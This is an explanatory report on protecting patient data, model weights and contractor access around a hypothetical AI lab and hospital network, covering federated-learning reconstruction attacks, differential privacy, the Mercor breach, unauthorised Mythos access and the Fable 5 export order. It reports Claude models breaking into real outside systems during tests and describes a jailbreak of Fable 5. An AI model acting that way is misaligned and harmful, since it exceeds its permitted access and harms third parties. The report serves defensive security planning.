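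3. A trust office, which handles the identifying details, replaces them with a pseudonym.
4. A transfer office attaches the pseudonym to the medical data and puts the result in a virtual room set aside for that question.
5. The researcher analyses the data there, in a programming notebook, and can't download it.

Researchers can enter only from specially protected computers, according to TMF's *Secure processing environments (SPE) for medical data*, an account of a 2024 workshop.

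The Datenhotel accepts only structured data, or data that the hospital can safely pseudonymise. This is a serious limit for A, because a language model would learn most from doctors' letters, which are hard to pseudonymise because a name or an unusual job can appear in any sentence. Researchers also have to use the tools provided, but the hospital is planning a larger environment where they could run their own code and train models.

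Without a check on outputs, data can leave the platform that holds it, as happened at UK Biobank, which has health data on half a million volunteers. The platform restricted downloads of participants' data, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked what those files contained. In April 2026, UK Biobank data was found for sale on a Chinese consumer website. UK Biobank (2026) traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers reported that somebody not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data before exporting it, and that nobody bought it.

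UK Biobank closed the platform and expects output checks to make a repeat impossible. That is probably too optimistic, since a checker would have to recognise altered data and can't stop anyone photographing a screen. The checks also take time to build. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) set out a plan to reopen in stages from September, first with no downloads, then with a limited number of manual checks, and with automated checks by early 2027. A notice for a University of Manchester meeting on 16 December still describes the reopening as staged.

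A trained model is much harder to check than a table, because nobody can look through billions of numbers and find a patient. Policies differ between environments. UK LLC, which links data from long-running British health studies, lets no model in or out. The University of Dundee releases models after a questionnaire and a report on simulated attacks. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the checks to the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak would do. If C followed UK LLC's policy, A could learn from statistics about the patients but couldn't train its model on them.

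### Sending the model to the hospitals

*Federated learning* leaves the records where they are and moves the model. A sends a copy to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns the changed weights. A averages these, sends out the new version, and repeats the process. A common formula gives hospitals with more records more influence:

*w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the value of a weight after training at hospital *k*, *n*ₖ is that hospital's number of records, and *n* is the total.

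Suppose C has two hospitals, in Cologne and Leipzig, and one of the model's weights starts at 0.50. Cologne trains on 3,000 records and ends up with 0.58. Leipzig trains on 1,000 and gets 0.42. The new value is

(3,000 × 0.58 + 1,000 × 0.42) / 4,000 = 0.54.

*Secure aggregation* lets A calculate this average without seeing either hospital's value. The hospitals first multiply their values by their record counts, giving 1,740 and 420. They agree on a secret random number, say 900. Cologne adds it and sends 2,640, while Leipzig subtracts it and sends −480. A adds the two messages to get 2,160 and divides by 4,000. Real systems choose the random numbers so that a single message reveals nothing, and they can keep working if a hospital drops out.

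With only two hospitals, though, secure aggregation hides nothing from the participants, because Leipzig can subtract its own 420 from the total to get Cologne's 1,740. The protection improves as more hospitals join, but an average can still reveal individual records.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, show how a curious participant could recover them.

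1. The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the average.
2. In many models, a token's entry in the update is non-zero only if the token appeared in the training text. This gives the attacker a list of the words the others used.
3. The attacker assembles likely sentences from the list.
4. For each sentence, the attacker calculates the update it would have caused and keeps the sentence if that matches part of the real one.
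5. The attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences, which makes the rest easier to find, and starts again.

In one test the attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences exactly, 51 of them in the first round, and produced no false ones. *SOMP* (2026), a method published eight months earlier for attacks by the server, recovered no exact sentences in the same study. Attacks are therefore improving quickly, and C shouldn't assume an update is safe just because current methods fail on it.

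The new attack works fully on only one family of model designs, and Shrikanth and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Recovery fell towards zero when the average covered a very large amount of text. Adding random noise stopped the attack at every level tested, but clipping, which limits the size of each update, had no effect.

The server is also a risk. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that an average from a small group can hold enough information for the server to attack. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes how a dishonest server can get around secure aggregation by altering the model it sends out. C therefore has to trust A to send an honest model, or inspect each version before training it. A also has to trust the hospitals, because secure aggregation would also hide a poisoned update.

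A's biggest obstacle is that each hospital needs the weights. Training often takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so A's model would need 32 TB, or 160 accelerators with 200 GB each. Few hospitals have that many. Even protected hardware would leave the weights exposed to anyone at C who could open the servers. A 7-billion-parameter model would need only 112 GB, which fits on one such accelerator, and losing it would harm A less.

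### A component that C can take back

Averaging mixes C's contribution with everyone else's, whereas FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps the contributions separate. FlexOlmo is a *mixture of experts*: each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a *router* selects which ones process each token.

1. Every data owner receives the same public model.
2. Each owner copies the blocks that will become its expert and trains the copy on its own data. The public model's weights stay frozen, so all the experts learn to work with the same partner.
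3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router which text suits its expert.
4. A coordinator puts the experts side by side and combines the lists into one router. The owners never train together or see one another's data.

To withdraw, an owner has the coordinator delete its expert and its list.

Shi and colleagues started with a public model of 7 billion parameters and added seven experts, bringing the total to 37 billion. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, compared with 47.6 for the best earlier method of merging separately trained models. They report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but 52.4 is about 24% higher than 42.4. The largest gains were in mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and programming (1.1 to 17.2), where the public model was very weak.

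With the data kept apart, a smaller version of FlexOlmo with three added experts scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored lower (46.3) with the same amount of computing and modestly higher (51.5) with twice as much. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

C should be careful about applying these results to patient records. The "private" datasets were stand-ins, such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. Each expert also trained on 50 billion tokens, equivalent to 50 million hospital letters of 1,000 tokens each. With fewer letters, C would have to train for less time or repeat them, and repetition encourages memorisation. Using separate experts doesn't prevent memorisation. With the mathematics expert included, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents tested. Shi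 and colleagues advise owners of private data to add differential privacy.

An expert also works only with the model it was trained against. If C trained one for A's main model, A would have to give C that model's weights. A could supply a smaller model instead, but then C's expert would improve only the smaller model.

Deletion works only if C can be sure that no copies remain. A might have kept a backup, or trained another model on the combined model's answers. An optional final step also tunes the router on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's data. A faint trace of C's data could remain in the router unless A repeated that step without the documents chosen to resemble C's data. C would have more control if it kept the expert at the hospital and ran the combined model itself.

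### Limiting what a model can learn about one patient

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would have been almost as likely to turn out the same way without any one record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

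The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. The table shows how certain the attacker could become by studying the model, if we ignore δ.

| ε | Largest change in the odds (*e*^ε) | Highest the 1% suspicion could rise |
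|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | Over 99.99% |

These are upper bounds, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But at ε = 8, C could promise its patients little based on the guarantee alone.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the usual method. At each training step, the trainer calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Shrinking limits the influence of an unusual record, and the noise hides what remains. Calculating separate gradients takes more memory and time than ordinary training. The privacy guarantee covers anything anyone later does with the weights.

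The noise also makes the model worse. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch at ε = 2. It scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 11% on trivia questions, while a similar model trained normally scored 61% and 40%. They judged their model about as useful as an ordinary one from five years earlier. However, they detected no memorisation when they tested about a million training samples.

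VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If one patient's records filled five sequences, the guarantee for that patient could weaken to ε = 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. C would need to treat all of a patient's records as one unit, which requires more noise. VaultGemma also spread its noise over about 518,000 sequences at each step. A hospital network with fewer records would have to accept more noise per record or a weaker guarantee.

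C could instead fine-tune an existing model privately, since only its own records need protection. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model this way on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then asked it to write articles on topics from the training set and measured the share of its claims that the original articles supported.

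| Training | New AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None on these articles | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8 the model learned nothing measurable about the AI topics and kept about a third of the gain on science. The differences were small, and the difference between ordinary training and ε = 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. But human raters found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. When it had failed to learn a fact, it tended to make one up, which is more dangerous in a hospital than leaving the fact out.

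A privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times. For C, this means a model might learn a common drug reaction despite the noise, but would not learn one seen in only two patients. Those two patients have the most to fear from a leak, but their reaction may also be the one a doctor most needs to know about.

### Removing records from a trained model

If C withdraws after ordinary or federated training, A can delete its files, but the records have already influenced weights throughout the model. According to Shi and colleagues, developers can remove that influence only to a limited extent. Machine unlearning adjusts the finished model to behave as though it had never seen certain data. This takes less computation than retraining, but a model that no longer repeats a letter in response to one question might still reveal it in response to another.

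The reliable way to remove the effect of C's records from a trained model is to return to a version saved before A trained on them and repeat the rest of the training without them. If A had added the records on day 20 of the invented 30-day job on 10,000 chips, repeating the last ten days would cost $7.2 million. If A had used them only in a final one-day stage, it could go back to the version from the day before without repeating any training. C should therefore insist that A train on C's records last and keep the earlier version.

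Requests from individual patients are harder to handle, because A can't repeat even one day of training for each one. It could collect the requests and leave those patients out of the next version. Differential privacy helps by limiting each patient's influence from the start, but it doesn't remove C's whole contribution.

None of this works on copies outside the partners' control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. The same is true of stolen weights. UK Biobank has a similar problem with data that researchers downloaded before it restricted downloads in 2024. It now plans to make those researchers confirm that they have deleted the data, and to audit some of them.

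### What C should choose

| Arrangement | What C must trust A and B to do | What A must reveal to C | What C can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment at C | A's staff must not lend logins or smuggle data out; B has no role | Its analysis code, and any model it brings in | Access, but not results already released |
| Federated learning | A must send honest models and not try to reconstruct records; B must protect the updates | The weights of the model being trained | Future rounds only |
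| Separate expert, sent to A | A and B must delete every copy on request | The shared starting model | The expert |
| Differential privacy | Nothing extra if C adds the noise; if A trains, A must add it correctly | Depends on where training happens | Nothing extra |

C should combine the first and third arrangements. A would send a model of perhaps 7 billion parameters whose loss it could accept. C would train an expert for that model inside its own secure environment, starting with records it can reliably pseudonymise, and keep the expert there. Hospital staff could use the combined model, and A would receive only checked scores. C could withdraw by switching the expert off, without relying on A or B to delete anything.

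A would get less than it wanted, because its main model would learn nothing from the patient data. If A needed the expert itself, C could train a second version with patient-level differential privacy and test it with attacks before deciding whether to release it. An ε of about 2 would be a reasonable target. C should release this version only if it still beat the starting model on medical questions, including those about rare conditions, and if the law allowed it to leave Germany.

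Several facts could change this choice. If A needed only statistics, C wouldn't have to train anything. If 50 other hospitals joined, federated learning with secure aggregation and added noise would look much better, because each patient would be harder to pick out and the same noise would harm the model less. If C lacked the staff or accelerators to train an expert, it could rent protected machines, but it would have to trust whoever ran them.

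## Admitting and removing contractors and outside evaluators

C can keep its patient records in-house, but A has to give D's people access to its systems, because data workers must see the files they label and evaluators must use the model they test. A therefore needs a procedure that covers each person's access from the first request to proof that the account is closed.

### From the first request to the first login

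Suppose D wants to add Moreau, an evaluator, for a 28-day test of the model's medical advice. D should state in its request what the test is, which systems she needs and when the work ends. A can then ask whether she could do the job with less access. If she will only write test questions, she can give them to a colleague who already has access, and she won't need an account that someone must remember to close.

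The next step is vetting. Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process* lists the checks in Britain's baseline standard for staff: identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record. D would normally do similar checks itself and send A the result. A should ask which checks D made in which country, and repeat a few of them, because one office may vet someone with a week of phone calls and another with only a scanned passport. Even a thorough check covers only a person's past, so somebody who has never stolen anything, or has never been caught, will pass.

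Moreau then signs an access agreement, which covers what she must keep secret, what A will monitor, and which duties continue after she leaves. It also forbids her to lend her login or hand the work to anyone else. The agreement can't stop a theft, but it means she can't claim that nobody explained the rules.

Moreau also needs a computer. A *managed laptop* is one whose settings and software A or D controls. With a *remote desktop*, she works on a machine that A runs, and her own computer only displays its screen and sends back her typing. No files reach her computer, and A can cut off her access without waiting for her to return a laptop. But she can still photograph the screen, and malicious software on her computer could watch or take over the session. Data workers, who see one batch of files at a time, could reasonably use a remote desktop from their own computers. Moreau will read the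 model's raw reasoning, so A should require her to use a remote desktop from a managed laptop.

Moreau has the same access rights as any evaluator at D, and they end on day 28 unless someone renews them. During the test she needs a supervisor at A who understands the work well enough to notice odd requests. The supervisor will still miss some warning signs. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes NIST's observation that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. Moreau's colleagues are at D, so D needs to name someone who will tell A about a serious concern without sending her whole personnel file.

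A should also inspect the test environment that D builds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. One evaluation partner had built all of these tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

### The draft SL5 standard's five vetting levels

Moreau's checks would fall well short of what Thiergart and colleagues want for people near the model weights. Their draft gives every position, including those held by developers from outside companies, one of five *sensitivity levels*, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what its holder can access.

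| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Secrecy agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks again | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and their references | Also accepting dual authorisation; giving notice of travel |
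| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same kinds of interview | Also special custody rules; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire used for US government security clearances. Employers would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if monitoring revealed a problem. Monitoring would range from periodic criminal checks and account audits to close observation of everything a custodian does in the most restricted systems.

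Only SenL-5 staff may enter the hardened rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. Everybody else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the escort's company must log what the visitor does. These rules take a lot of staff time. If Moreau spent 20 eight-hour days in such a room and both authorised people had to be custodians, her visit would use 320 hours of their time. A would do better to bring her tests into the weight enclave while she stays outside.

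Thiergart and colleagues call the five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that even this is enough against a leading state, and they list the sufficiency of private vetting as an open question. A company may use only sources that the law lets it see, which exclude intelligence files. A foreign service can also give its recruit a clean history or pressure an honest employee after the interviews. The draft suggests involving governments through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers. It also requires two people for the most dangerous actions, which partly makes up for weak vetting.

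Two smaller open questions matter more to D: how to judge whether a check on a non-American is equivalent to a check on an American, and whether employers can carry out the proposed monitoring in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. D's workers are in several countries, so A should treat vetting as a filter for obvious problems and limit D's access so that a few dishonest workers could do only limited harm.

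### Accounts that outlive the job

Suppose D has 200 workers on the project and 10% leave each month, so it loses and replaces about 20 people a month. If closing an account takes five days, the average number of departed workers whose accounts are still live is

(20 departures / 30 days) × 5 days ≈ 3.3.

The average number of accounts still live after their holders have left is the rate of departures multiplied by the delay in removing access. If that average is a little over three and departures are spread randomly, at least one such account will be live about 96% of the time. Making this rare requires a much shorter delay.

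| Time taken to close an account | Live accounts of former workers on an average day |
|---|---|
| One hour | 0.03 |
| One day | 0.7 |
| Five days | 3.3 |
| Eight days | 5.3 |
| 30 days | 20 |

A might wait eight days if some of the workers belonged to a subcontractor that took three days to tell D. A has no contract with the subcontractor and may not even know its name. The draft standard would have each supplier pass its security obligations down to its own suppliers, and would extend checks to suppliers four or five steps removed from the lab. The NIST rules it builds on also suggest keeping a list of everyone authorised to work on a system. That list is more useful to A than the clause about obligations, because A can compare it with its accounts. A should refuse an account to anyone whose name and actual employer are not on the list.

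High turnover also makes it harder to admit people safely. If vetting takes two weeks, the same formula gives about nine recruits waiting at any time, and D will be tempted to let them start early. They could practise on public examples until their checks are complete. Over a year, about 440 people will have had access to the work of a 200-person team, so A should assume that anything it shows to all D's data workers will eventually become known outside.

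Shared accounts make it almost impossible to remove one worker. Workers may share a login because each extra account costs money, or because one of them is quietly passing tasks to a relative. If five people know a password and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any month, the chance that at least one has left is 41% after one month and 96% after six. D can't close the account without interrupting the others, and the log can't show who did what. A should charge nothing for extra accounts and require each worker to log in with their own hardware key. Workers could still lend their keys, but two people in different cities couldn't use the same key at the same time.

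When Moreau's test ends, she returns the laptop, D closes her login, and A ends her sessions, cancels her tokens and deletes the key it registered for her. A must also look for anything she set up that doesn't depend on her login, such as a nightly script with its own token, and either hand it over to someone else or shut it down.

A should then confirm that Moreau's access has ended. D can send the time it closed the login, and A can try one of Moreau's old tokens to check that every service refuses it. A can also compare its live accounts with D's current list of workers once a week, which will catch unreported departures if D keeps the list up to date. If every data worker's account also expired each Friday unless a team leader renewed it, a forgotten account would last at most a week. None of this proves that Moreau kept no photographs, which is another reason to decide carefully what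 to show her.

### The breach at Mercor

A breach at one such contractor firm in 2026 exposed several AI labs at once. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

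The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites court filings and the hackers' own claims, which describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. According to Wired reporting summarised by The Next Web, the labs feared for their methods as well as the workers' data, because Mercor's files might show how each lab chose and labelled its training examples. It is unclear how much of this the thieves got. Their concern makes sense because a labeller's instructions have to explain what a good answer looks like, which is part of a lab's training method. A supplier that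 works for several rival labs holds such information about each of them, so a thief who can't get into any of the labs may still learn something useful about all of them by breaking into the supplier.

### Outsiders reach Mythos

The Mercor leak may have had a second victim, Anthropic, within days. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had been using it since the first day. The report cited one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen, and Anthropic confirmed much less than it described.

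| | What Anthropic said | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems | A handful of people in a private Discord channel got in on announcement day and kept using the model |
| Route | No explanation | One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address |
| Harm | No evidence of effects on its core systems or beyond that supplier | The group did not use the model for cybersecurity |

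The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which is strong evidence that it had access. How it got in is less certain. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group knew the pattern of Anthropic's addresses for other models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that information from the earlier Mercor leak helped the group guess the model's address. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) adds that the group used internet-sleuthing tools common among security researchers.

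Several outlets repeated this account, but they relied on Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published findings that confirm or correct it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) responds to later incidents in which models got into outside systems.

If the reported chain is right, a different control failed at each step.

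| Step | Control that failed |
|---|---|
| A malicious version of LiteLLM reached Mercor | Checks on outside packages |
| Thieves copied material about several labs | Separation between clients, and deletion of old files |
| The leak helped reveal where Anthropic put its models | Changing the naming pattern after the leak |
| A contractor's access worked on a model outside the contractor's job | Authorisation for each model |
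| Other people used that access | Tying an account to one person and device |
| The group used the model for two weeks | Monitoring and prompt removal |

The fourth failure matters most. The server should have checked whether the account was allowed to use Mythos, and returned an error even if the guessed name was correct. With that check, the Mercor leak would not have helped the group. Shane Fry, a security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, described the trick as reportedly "just changing a model name". If a name was all that kept the contractor out, Anthropic was treating it as a password, although many people could work it out and nobody had a reason to keep it secret.

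Even a perfect check would have left many approved users. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that 40 companies had access, while The Next Web counted 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 more organisations. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen. If 40 companies each admitted 50 people, and each person had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also thought that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had done so.

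### LLaMA and Linwei Ding

Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could at least switch off the group's access. Meta could not do this after LLaMA leaked in 2023, when somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan about a week after the model was announced. Meta had approved each researcher's application, but once one copy leaked, people could download the weights without approval.

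Employees can also steal. In the best-documented case in AI, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, had legitimate access to designs for the company's AI supercomputers. According to US prosecutors, for about a year Ding copied text from confidential files into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly working with technology companies in China. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was at work there. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

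Background checks probably would not have helped, because Ding began his second career after Google hired him. SenL-3's rules on second jobs and foreign contacts target this behaviour, but they rely on the employee to report it. Upload limits or a remote desktop that prevents copying text out would have been more reliable. The conviction may deter others, but it did not recover the secrets.

### What the workers object to

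Much of the burden of these controls falls on contractors. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers producing training data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company. noyb calls these checks invasive and says that the platform repeats them without explanation.

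*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found that Scale AI broke the law. But the workers' agreement is a weak defence of the practices, since anyone who refuses gets no work.

Mercor's contractors have a more concrete complaint, because they allege that data about them has already leaked. Mercor faces at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database. The exposed data included biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor collected and shared information improperly, but the courts have not yet ruled on this.

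The companies need identity checks because a vetted worker could otherwise sell the account to somebody who would have failed the vetting, and remote hiring makes this hard to spot. The objection is strongest when a company collects more than the check requires and then keeps it. If D took one screenshot per worker per minute, it would collect 96,000 from its 200 workers in an eight-hour day. These would show A's files and instructions as well as the workers' habits, so D would be archiving the material that A wanted to protect. If D kept the screenshots for 90 working days, the archive would hold more than eight million images.

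A remote desktop allows a less intrusive arrangement. A can log on its own machine which files a worker opens, so it needs no tracker on the worker's computer. D can check the worker's face once with a trained agent present, give the worker a hardware key, and delete the video after recording that the check succeeded. It could repeat the check when somebody replaces a lost key or an account shows signs of sharing, and tell the worker why. A would catch fewer people who lend their keys than it would with constant face checks, but that seems acceptable for workers who see one batch of files and never touch the model.

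### Which work to bring in-house

A could avoid some of these difficulties by employing the workers itself. It would know immediately when a worker left, and no outside firm would hold its labelling instructions alongside those of its rivals. An outside firm may also be partly owned by a competitor of its clients. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, according to the Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites, and Scale's clients include Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google.

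Employment has limits too. A can't keep a specialist in every disease and language on its payroll for a few hours' work a month. It also can't employ its own independent evaluators, because their findings would carry less weight if A paid their salaries and decided their promotions. Employing people doesn't guarantee that they can be trusted either, since Ding was an employee.

It makes sense to divide the work between A and D according to the material it involves. Suppose 40 of D's 200 workers write the instructions explaining what A wants its model to learn, and A hires its own employees to do that work instead. If 2% of them leave each month and A closes accounts within a day, a departed employee's account will be active about 3% of the time. Departures among D's remaining 160 workers will still leave between two and three accounts active on an average day, but each will give access to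 only one batch of files and will expire on Friday.

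## Nationality, location and export law

A may need a government licence for one of D's evaluators to have access but not for another with the same role, employer and type of laptop. Other laws restrict where patient records may go and how employers may monitor their staff. The answers to most of these legal questions depend on four facts.

| Fact | Why it matters | Example in the project |
|---|---|---|
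| The user's nationality | Showing technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it | An Indian engineer reads code at A's office in California |
| The user's location | Sending something abroad is an export, even to a compatriot | A's American researcher opens a file while visiting C |
| The machine's location | Local courts and police can reach it | C's records are on servers in Germany |
| Who can give the operator orders | A company must obey governments with power over it | A US court orders B to hand over files stored in Europe |

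### Exports that never leave the country

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. An export can be a shipment or a transfer over the internet. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a *deemed export* as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If the code the Indian engineer reads is controlled, A has exported it to India and may need a licence.

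The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), and people with refugee or asylum status. Everyone else counts as foreign, including staff on work visas. Organisations incorporated abroad also count as foreign, so C is a foreign person regardless of its employees' nationalities.

A similar rule applies outside the United States. If A lawfully sends controlled code to D's office in Poland and D shows it to a Brazilian colleague there, D has made a *deemed re-export* to Brazil, unless an exception applies.

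Agencies also determine nationality differently. The Commerce Department would treat someone who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the State Department's rules for military technology, a release to a person counts as an export to every country where that person has held citizenship. A single "nationality" field in A's records would therefore not be enough.

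### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person worldwide. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

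| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

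Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, but never one covering all foreigners worldwide.

### Why Commerce acted and Anthropic objected

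David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

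In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic argued that recalling models for faults of this size would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

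Anthropic later tested the technique on at least eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, Commerce's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

The company ran these tests itself, but other researchers could repeat most of them, and the government published no technical evidence to the contrary. The available evidence therefore suggests that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, though it doesn't rule out that a worse one would have followed. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with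 Anthropic over military uses of its models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its models as dangerous.

### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein separates the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model, which raise different legal questions.

| What a foreign person gets | Why it might be an export | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | Commerce would first have to control them |
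| Answers | An answer could contain information needed to make a controlled item | The letter named no such item and covered the models as a whole |
| Permission to ask questions | Enough answers could help a rival to train an imitation | The user never sees the weights or source code |

The main dispute was over the third row. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies had widely relied on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though an expert can sometimes work back from object code to source code. The fact that someone might laboriously imitate a model from its answers is therefore a weak reason to treat each answer as a release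 of the model.

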